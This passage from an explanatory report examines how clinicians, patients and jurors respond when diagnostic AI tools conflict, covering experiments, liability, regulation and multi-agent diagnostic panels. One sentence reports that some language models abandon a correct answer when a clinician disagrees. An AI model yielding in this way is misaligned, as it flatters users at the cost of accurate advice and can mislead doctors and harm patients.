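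In two cases, the system's map seems to have led some of the 30 optometrists away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have made. The system diagnosed one eye as normal, but its map showed small areas of an abnormal membrane on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed the membrane. In the other case, the system diagnosed dry macular degeneration, but its map marked possible fluid. Eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which can damage sight quickly and needs prompt treatment. On matching scans without the map, no more than two of the 30 gave a diagnosis that differed from the reference diagnosis.

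These two cases exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers picked them afterwards for their obvious differences. The matching scans also came from different patients. The minority may not have been wrong, since Carmichael and colleagues concede that some specialists could reasonably have read the scans the same way.

### Lay people advised by several AIs

Researchers have tested disagreement between separate AIs more directly with lay people, though not on medical tasks. For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made a first prediction, read the AI advice and then gave a final answer.

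In the experiment, 260 participants received advice from one, three or five AIs. The other 88 received advice from three AIs with human names and faces, but the names and faces made no significant difference to accuracy. Each AI was right in 70% of cases, but the AIs were wrong about different people, so the experiment recreated predictive multiplicity on a small scale.

Three AIs helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

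How the AIs split mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of five AIs after first giving a different answer.

| How the five AIs divided | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI made participants significantly less willing to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% was not statistically significant. On all three tasks, participants still became more accurate after seeing four AIs agree and one disagree.

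When the AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and participants became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and hesitation. But the AIs probably split on the harder cases, where a majority of one is weak evidence, so the advice may have been little help even to participants who were not confused.

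When two tools conflict, the split is even, so the three-to-two result is the most relevant. People who saw a three-to-two split mostly kept their first answer and gained nothing from the advice.

In another experiment, showing disagreement had no effect on decisions. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. A medical system might similarly give one verdict from an X-ray and another from the patient's record.

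When the two verdicts disagreed, participants corrected 46.2% of the AI's errors if the verdicts were hidden and 46.7% if they were shown. When the verdicts agreed, showing them made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The share of the AI's errors that participants corrected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

Participants were right to ignore the disagreement, although they couldn't have known that. The researchers had selected the cars so that the overall verdict was correct 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore uninformative too, but it still influenced participants. In medicine, disagreement can be a useful warning, as the Stanford experiment on brain scans showed. Participants could also fall back on the overall verdict, which a doctor with two separate tools doesn't have.

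*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports earlier experiments in which participants decided, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Adding a second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right. Accuracy did not improve in the first experiment, and in the second it fell in two of the four groups that received second opinions.

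In the second experiment, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI, although people had written all the second opinions. The label made no significant difference. However, the median participant spent only 206 seconds on 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each, or about ten seconds per review. Few people can have read the reviews properly at that speed, so many probably relied on the advice because they had little other information. Doctors who have examined the patient should have more.

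### Over-reliance on a single wrong tool

A hospital that uses only one tool avoids conflicting advice but risks having clinicians follow that tool's errors. In the Lahore trial described earlier, physicians with access to some flawed AI suggestions scored nearly 12 percentage points lower than those whose suggestions were all accurate, even though both groups had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers.

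In one planted error that Bihorac describes, the patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been shown. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. Because the average score includes those who didn't, it probably understates the harm to physicians who read the errors.

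Wrong AI advice can also make doctors more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Explanations may not prevent such errors. Bihorac reports that when biased predictions misled US clinicians, showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

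Doctors do not always follow a tool when it is wrong. The sepsis physicians who saw one recommendation made far better decisions than they would have by always following it. Most were specialists, and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. The advice still influenced them somewhat. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and poor recommendations influenced them about as much as good ones.

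A second tool that named myasthenia gravis might have prompted the Lahore physicians to reconsider the drooping eyelids. Nobody appears to have tested this. In the earlier example of two independent tools that are each 90% accurate, Tool B's disagreement would flag 9 of Tool A's 10 errors among 100 patients, but it would also cast doubt on 9 correct answers.

A doctor who guessed in the 18 disputed cases would get about 9 of them wrong, plus the one that both tools misdiagnosed. That makes about 10 errors, the same number as always following Tool A. The second tool helps only if the doctor can do better than guess, for example by examining the patient again or ordering a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses.

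### Paralysis

These experiments could hardly have detected whether two confident, opposite answers might leave a doctor unable to decide. The sepsis physicians had to choose a treatment, the optometrists had to choose one diagnosis, and Hussain and colleagues gave their physicians no option to wait or look for more information.

The limited evidence suggests that conflicting advice makes clinicians uncomfortable more than it stops them from deciding. Sepsis physicians who saw several options made optimal decisions about as often as they did without advice. In the myeloma experiment, most physicians changed their choice when the evidence conflicted, and they became less sure of that choice. One physician who learned that the model's training data included no similar patients said there was "no good, right answer".

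That remark may have been accurate. Four sepsis physicians also said they took the AI's advice to mean there was no right answer, and three of them had seen several options. On a difficult case, this could be useful to know, provided the doctor can still act. Acting despite such doubts is harder for a doctor who has minutes to choose a stroke treatment than for one who can see the patient again next week.

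### Siding with the first impression

A doctor who has already formed an opinion might trust whichever tool agrees with it. The results of Tsuchiya and Baba fit this pattern. In the income task with three AIs, participants who began with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60% of the time when one AI gave the same answer as they did.

Agreement from one AI made participants more likely to keep their first answer, even when it was wrong. Participants who began with the wrong answer kept it about 10% of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but about 54% of the time when one AI agreed with them. The pattern was the same but weaker in the other two tasks.

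By contrast, most of the myeloma physicians who had chosen red abandoned it when the model favoured blue, even though the trial still supported their first choice. But they had made that choice moments earlier from a chart on a screen. A radiologist who has spotted a shadow on an X-ray, or a doctor who has known the patient for years, may be less likely to change their mind.

A tool sometimes matches a doctor's first impression because the doctor has told the tool about it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 US physicians in which an AI that had seen a physician's list of three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of the exchanges analysed. When the AI gave its list first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%.

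Doctors can record their own opinion before they see any AI advice. This shows later whether they changed their mind, but it may not improve their decisions. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall.

### Siding with the more alarming answer

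Doctors may also favour the tool that reports disease, because missing a cancer usually seems worse than ordering a needless scan. Fear of blame could have the same effect. The optometrists' choices offer some support for this. In one case 7 of 30 chose the more serious condition suggested by the map, and in the other 11 of 30 did, though most kept the milder diagnosis in both cases.

Even bad warnings affected the sepsis physicians' decisions. When the system advised against a treatment that experts had rated highly, physicians chose that treatment in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without advice. Only one system gave advice, so the result doesn't show how a physician would weigh a warning against another tool's reassurance.

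In the myeloma experiment, 9 of the 32 physicians changed their choice when the model predicted that the red treatment would improve survival but cause worse side effects. In a similar case where the patient would not have qualified for the trial, 12 switched to the blue treatment. Far more switched when the model predicted no survival benefit, so these physicians seem to have responded more to what the warning was about than to simply being warned.

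Favouring the alarming tool is sometimes right. In the invented case of the smoker, the probability of cancer was 28% after Tool A flagged the X-ray and Tool B cleared it, which is high enough to justify a CT scan. Favouring the alarming tool is a mistake when it raises so many false alarms that its flag barely changes the estimated probability of disease.

### Extra tests

None of these experiments measured whether conflicting advice leads doctors to order more tests. The best clue comes from a study in which a single tool reduced testing. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making* (2024), physicians assessed patients with wrist injuries with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool asked for an additional CT scan in 14% of cases, compared with 28% for those without it. Those with the tool could also make a diagnosis without a scan or a senior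 colleague's help in 75% of cases, compared with 52%.

If one clear answer spares some patients a scan, two contradictory answers might lead doctors to order those scans after all. This is only an inference. Doctors might instead ignore both tools and decide as they would have without them, in which case the hospital would lose the savings from the first tool but would not order more tests than before.

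Testing every patient the tools disagree about can be sensible when disagreements are rare, but the number of tests rises quickly when they are common. If the Sheffield hospital had used the most and least specific of the chest X-ray products and sent every disputed case for CT, it would have scanned at least about 2,040 people, although only 72 patients in the whole study had a visible lung cancer. A clinician would need another way to choose which disputed cases to scan.

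### Extra time and workload

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, lay people took longer to decide about each film review when a second opinion often disagreed with the AI, but not significantly longer when it usually agreed. The extra time therefore seems to have come mainly from the disagreements rather than the extra reading. The effect was small, and it disappeared in a third experiment that let participants choose when to see a second opinion.

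There are no comparable figures for clinicians. Sivaraman and colleagues report a median of 106 seconds per decision across all their groups, which does not show whether several options slowed anyone down. The optometrists took between 16 minutes and three hours over their 30 cases, probably because some were doing other things at the same time. The researchers therefore could not compare times with and without AI.

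The sepsis physicians' comments suggest that some kinds of advice feel like more work. Eight physicians complained that the system added to their burden. Three of them had seen several options, five had seen treatments to avoid, and none had seen only one recommendation. Ratings of how easy the system was to use did not differ significantly between the groups, so only a small minority may have felt this way.

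Short delays add up when conflicts are common. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays a day with two tools and spends two extra minutes on each conflict. If the tools disagree about 12% of patients, as the two stroke programs did, this takes 24 minutes a day. If they disagree about 39%, the rate implied by the most and least specific Sheffield products, it takes 78 minutes. Few radiologists could spare that much time, and if most of the conflicts were false alarms, they might start dismissing them without a proper look, as physicians already do with many drug warnings.

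## Who answers for the choice when a clinician sides with one tool?

When two tools contradict each other, any decision a clinician makes goes against one of them. In the invented case of the 62-year-old smoker, a doctor who orders a CT scan overrules Tool B, and one who sends the patient home overrules Tool A. If the doctor sends the patient home and the patient turns out to have cancer, the family's lawyer will find A's warning on file if the hospital has kept both results.

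The doctor usually answers for the decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone suing for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. Whether there was a breach depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Overruling a tool is therefore not negligent in itself, but a tool's warning may change what a jury expects of a competent doctor.

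Courts have had little chance to settle how much a warning should count. Bettelheim reports in Axios that there are few precedents. Richard Anderson, who heads the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge invented cases. Each experiment described here gave the doctor only one AI tool, so applying the results to two conflicting tools is an inference.

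### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

The Axios article is mainly about research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants were told the AI's error rate.

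| What jurors heard about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less harsh on a radiologist who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests this is because people often assume AI gets everything right.

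The radiologist had missed a real disease in every version, so the AI was right whenever it disagreed. The experiment therefore shows how jurors treat a doctor who dismissed a correct warning, but not how they would treat one who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a risky biopsy.

If two tools conflicted, jurors would hear that one AI found the bleed and the other did not. The doctor's lawyer could argue that the bleed was easy to miss, since even a specialised program missed it. Jurors would also learn from the conflict that AI makes mistakes, which might have the same effect as telling them an error rate. But the patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor had a correct warning and chose the more convenient answer. Nobody appears to have tested which argument would persuade more jurors.

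### Treatment advice and standard care

Jurors also seem to care whether the doctor followed standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. The new participants included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US malpractice cases usually go to a lay jury.

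In the repeat, participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

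| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

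All three groups rated doctors significantly lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, ratings did not differ significantly between doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two choices equivalent, which slightly overstates the result for the German physicians. The data for that group are consistent with a difference of up to about 0.67 points in favour of accepting the advice, nearly as large as the 0.72 points found for standard advice.

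The results weaken Anderson's argument that following AI advice that departs from standard care can put a doctor at legal risk. Participants did not think that following such advice was less reasonable than rejecting it. But both groups of lay people gave their highest ratings to doctors who accepted standard advice.

If one tool recommends standard treatment and another recommends something unusual, the standard treatment is probably easier to defend, because the doctor can cite both usual practice and an AI. Usual practice helps less when the tools disagree about a diagnosis. Guidelines may cover what to do about a possible nodule, but they can't settle whether a particular shadow is one.

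### Companies and hospitals

A doctor who sides with the wrong tool may want its maker to share the blame. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the software developer liable, because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the makers of two conflicting tools both used similar terms, neither might have to answer for the result.

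The public also consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim. Radiologists were divided in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

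In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm caused by products they require doctors to use. The proposal suits a case in which one required tool misleads a doctor, but it is harder to apply when a hospital requires two tools that give conflicting diagnoses, because the doctor may have used both as intended and still had to reject one. A doctor who follows a personal chatbot over the hospital's own tool would probably have a weaker claim to protection.

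### When AI results stay on file

Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on stored images. Watts, a medical-imaging manager who founded an AI company, decided against this for a system of 19 hospitals. Radiologists there could see the computer's marks on mammograms, but the hospitals deleted the marks from permanent storage.

Watts recommends this approach in a trade column, citing an experiment in which six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

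The researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be deleted after one session and kept in the patient's file after the other two. In one of those two, a box also marked any suspicious area. One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five. The table shows their errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless CT scans recommended when the AI said "abnormal" |
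|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists recommended significantly more needless scans when they expected the AI results to stay on file (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Keeping the AI results on file had a small effect, although Watts calls the findings striking. Only eight X-rays had a false alarm, and five radiologists read each one, so the gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two of 40 decisions. Seeing a wrong AI result did far more damage, whether or not it was kept. The pressure may be greater in a real hospital, though, where a doctor who contradicts a result on file could end up in court.

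If a hospital keeps the results of two conflicting tools, the record will show that the doctor disagreed with at least one of them, whatever the doctor decides. The doctor might still choose the more alarming result, because a missed cancer seems more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless scan. Deleting both results would remove some of that pressure, but it would also hide the conflict from the next doctor and from anyone who later investigates an injury. Keeping only one result could be even worse, because the file would not show that the tools had disagreed.

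### How patients react to a disagreement

Patients who see their reports may also notice that a doctor has contradicted an AI. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having had a lung cancer screening scan. Each read one of four reports, then chose between a repeat CT in six months and an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan, and rated the radiologist.

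| Report | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose the test the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone recommends waiting | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI both recommend waiting | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist recommends more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist recommends less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist gave the same advice in the first, second and fourth reports, and participants trusted it less only when an AI had recommended more. Their measurements of the nodule differed only slightly, at 9 millimetres for the AI and 7 for the radiologist. Participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider in that case, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with 7.45 to 7.58 in the other groups.

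The averages don't show how reactions varied with people's preferences for medical care. People who usually want as much care as possible, about 40% of the sample, particularly liked a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI. Those who prefer to avoid care, about 19%, disliked that radiologist but did not favor one who recommended less. Madanay suggests that this group may have trusted the AI's accuracy, or that the mention of cancer may have frightened them.

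Few of the participants were likely to be candidates for lung screening. But research on mammograms also suggests that a conflict can make people want more tests. Patients with a previous abnormal mammogram were more likely to seek follow-up if the AI and the radiologist disagreed, especially if the AI had flagged the abnormality, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* reports that conflicting AI results can also affect trust and anxiety, and that giving patients context may help.

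A patient who saw two AI results and a radiologist's opinion might be reassured that one AI agreed with the radiologist, or might notice only the other AI's warning. Madanay's experiment doesn't settle this because it had only one AI, which either agreed with the radiologist or didn't.

### The pressure to order more tests

Jurors, patients and medical records all seem to give doctors reason to order tests. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named lawsuits as a source of stress.

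Ordering a scan whenever either tool flags a patient looks like the safest policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer, Tool A alone flags 80 of the patients with cancer and 90 healthy patients. If the tools' errors are independent, scanning everyone whom either tool flags would catch 92 cancers but send 171 healthy patients for a scan. Many doctors would accept those 81 extra needless scans to find 12 more cancers.

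The trade-off is worse when cancer is rare. If only 1.4% of patients had a visible cancer, as in Sheffield, the same policy would mean about 53 more needless scans for each extra cancer found. It would be worse still if the tools tended to miss the same cancers. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order the scan in either situation, because a jury would hear about one missed cancer but not the dozens of healthy people who avoided a scan.

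Whether doctors would do this is unknown. The juror and patient experiments did not measure what doctors order, and the radiologists who read X-rays with supposed AI results saw only one result at a time.

### Is an AI tool like a colleague?

Doctors have long asked colleagues for second opinions and have ways of handling disagreement with them. Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that these methods don't carry over to AI.

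One argument starts with two doctors who are what philosophers call epistemic peers: they have similar expertise and have seen the same evidence. Neither can assume the other is wrong, so a disagreement should make both less confident. They can then compare their reasons. One may persuade the other, or both may decide they need another test. The doctor in charge still makes the final decision, but must be able to justify rejecting the colleague's view.

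Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI tool can't take part in this exchange because it finds correlations in data instead of reasoning from medical evidence. Software that highlights which inputs affected a result doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor still has to supply the medical explanation. The doctor therefore has the burden of proof. A tool that is usually accurate is hard to dismiss, but the doctor can't check its reasoning or change its answer by pointing out a mistake.

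Kempt and Nagel accept that proven accuracy is a reason to trust a diagnostic tool in general, but say that using it to settle a particular dispute only selects one side without resolving the disagreement. Someone must also be responsible for the diagnosis, and a machine can't be. These points respond to the objection that accuracy should be enough, since doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work and could perhaps rely on a well-tested tool in the same way.

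They compare the tool to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and dies before the two doctors can discuss it. They think the surviving doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record. This works better as an argument about responsibility than about what to believe, because the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right. A doctor can also use a tool's result as evidence without knowing the reasons for it, as the likelihood ratios showed.

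Kempt and Nagel discuss a rival view that any second opinion, human or automated, is further evidence for the doctor to weigh and does not shift the burden of proof. They object that doctors treat a colleague's opinion as the judgment of an equal, not as another test result. That may be true of colleagues, but the outputs of two conflicting tools seem better treated as evidence. Neither tool can explain its diagnosis, so a doctor who rejects one cannot justify the choice just by pointing to the other.

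The argument dates from before chatbots were common, and they complicate it because they give reasons and respond to objections. But this is not yet a reliable exchange between peers, because some models drop a correct answer when a clinician disagrees, as the experiments described earlier showed.

### Asking another human

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI diagnosis contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. If the two diagnoses agree, no further opinion is needed. This would save doctors' time while leaving a human responsible for every diagnosis. Germany's breast cancer screening programme already requires a second expert to check the first physician's reading. Under the rule, an AI could do that check, and a second physician would be needed only if the AI disagreed with the first.

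In their reply, *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) describe the burden of proof as symmetrical. They expect conflicts to become more common as AI spreads, because hospitals adopt it partly to find abnormalities that doctors would miss. The rule would then require more second opinions and save less time.

There is a good case that doctors should have reasons for accepting a tool's answer as well as for rejecting it. A doctor who agrees with an AI can be wrong too, and under the rule nobody else would check the decision.

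When two tools contradict each other on a yes/no question, the rule would always require another physician, because one of the tools must contradict whatever the doctor thinks. If the tools disagreed on 12% of patients, as the two stroke programs did, a radiologist with 100 cases a day would need 12 second opinions. A hospital with only one radiologist on duty at night could not provide them quickly enough for a stroke patient. The rule also assumes that the doctor has formed an initial diagnosis, but a doctor who consulted the tools because the case was unclear may not have one.

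Another opinion could still help the doctor legally. According to Bettelheim, later research by Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk and make jurors less likely to think the doctors had failed in their duty of care. That research supports checking in general, not Kempt and Nagel's specific rule.

### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software for clinicians from this category, but only if it doesn't analyse medical images and clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital's X-ray tool may therefore be a regulated device while a text-based tool that contradicts it is not. The agency revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, but the guidance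 is about individual products and doesn't cover what clinicians should do when two of them conflict.

The agency is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, according to Bettelheim. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring their products' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring that is not tied to a product's actual risk. Monitoring each product separately would not show how often its diagnoses conflict with another product's.

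The European Union's AI Act goes further on human oversight by requiring makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance and override their output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Hospitals must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, so deleting a result from the patient's file would not necessarily remove every record of it.

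As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as August 2028. The duties concern a person overseeing one system and do not mention conflicts between systems. A doctor with two contradictory results may override either, but the Act gives no guidance on which.

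## Should a system show the conflict, merge the answers or pick one?

A hospital can decide in advance what its software should do when two tools contradict each other, instead of leaving each doctor to work it out. It has five main options: use only one tool, merge the outputs into one answer, let AI agents discuss the case and issue one answer, show every answer, or show a conflict only when it could change the patient's care. Nobody appears to have compared all five by testing them with clinicians. Most of the evidence comes from running software on stored cases, and much of it concerns several copies of one model rather than products from different companies.

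### Use one tool, chosen by local testing

The simplest policy is to use only one tool, which avoids the conflict. The hospital runs each candidate on its own past patients, compares the results with the confirmed diagnoses, and keeps the best one at a threshold that suits its patients. The choice can matter a great deal, since in Sheffield the most sensitive product flagged nearly four times as many cancers as the least sensitive.

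A tool can be good at detecting one finding and poor at another, so the hospital needs to test every finding that matters to it. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) compared the output of a chest X-ray tool called DrAid with the final radiology reports of 9,775 patients at a hospital in Vietnam. DrAid flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts in the reports and 93% of the cases of air around the lung, but only 77% of the tuberculosis cases. It recognised only 55% of the X-rays reported as normal.

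The same figures show how easily a local test can mislead. Radiologists could see DrAid's findings when they wrote the reports, so any mistake they copied from the tool counted as correct. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays. A fairer test would compare the tool's findings with evidence it could not influence, such as a biopsy, a later CT scan or reports from readers who had not seen its output.

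Even a well-chosen tool makes mistakes, and under this policy the hospital has no second tool to catch them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, Tool B would have caught 12 of the 20 cancers that Tool A missed, or 5 if the tools' errors were correlated. The hospital misses those cancers but has fewer false alarms and no conflicts. It also has to repeat the test after every software update, and it can't stop a doctor or a patient from asking a chatbot.

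### Merge the outputs

Voting also gives the doctor a single answer, but it uses every tool. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three are always wrong about the same patients, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than one tool. Real tools fall between these two cases.

Two tools that contradict each other can't produce a majority, so the hospital needs a rule, such as flagging a patient if either tool does, or only if both do. In the same example, with independent errors, switching from the "either" rule to the "both" rule cuts false alarms from 171 to 9, but also cuts the number of cancers caught from 92 to 48. The choice depends on whether a missed diagnosis or a needless scan is worse, which will differ between lung cancer and a harmless cyst.

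Averaging the tools' scores loses information. Scores of 90% and 10% average to 50%, and so do two scores of 50%. When the scores are 90% and 10%, one tool may have detected something the other missed, and a doctor might want another look at the image. When both scores are 50%, both tools are uncertain, and the doctor might want a different test.

An average can mislead even when the tools agree. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated tools, 94% of the patients who got an 80% risk from both were ill, but the average of the two scores is still 80%. If a hospital had enough patients whom both tools had assessed, it could correct this with a formula fitted to those patients.

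### Let AI agents discuss the case

In a system of AI agents, each agent is usually a copy of a language model with its own instructions, such as "reason like a radiologist". The agents read the case, comment on one another's answers and agree on a single answer. Designers hope this discussion will correct mistakes that a vote would leave uncorrected.

*Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a "council" of five copies of GPT-4 on 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam. A unanimous answer was final. Otherwise, a facilitator program summarised the copies' reasoning, asked a question about the point in dispute and had them answer again, until they all agreed. The council answered 97%, 93% and 94% of the questions correctly in the exam's three stages.

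Going by the published percentages, the copies disagreed at first on about 65 questions. A majority vote would have been right on about 46 of those. Discussion was right on about 54, because it corrected ten of the majority's errors and spoiled two of its correct answers. That is a gain of only about eight questions out of 325. On about seven other questions, all five copies chose the same wrong answer at the start, so they didn't discuss it.

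Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) also decides what information to collect. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. One language model plays five roles: one ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one limits costs and one checks for consistency. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis.

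The researchers used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate model had access to each patient's file and gave the panel only the information it requested.

| System, all using OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, merged into one answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

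One panel was much cheaper than the model alone, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. Merging several panels produced about 11 more correct diagnoses than a single panel, and each additional correct diagnosis cost roughly $68,000.

Newer results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system was right on 83% of the 304 cases, compared with 22% for general physicians working unaided and 36% for those who could use textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. 박 also reports the objection that hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists, whom the study did not include.

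Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that this accuracy depended heavily on which underlying model the system used, and that the system's gains were limited in emergencies. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the experiment was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital. The 304 cases also included no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

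One of the 2025 cases suggests why the panel sometimes does better. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. The model alone raised the possibility of a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, ordered a test to confirm the answer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. It succeeded because it obtained a new fact, which it could not have got by debating the existing ones.

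### What goes wrong in the discussions

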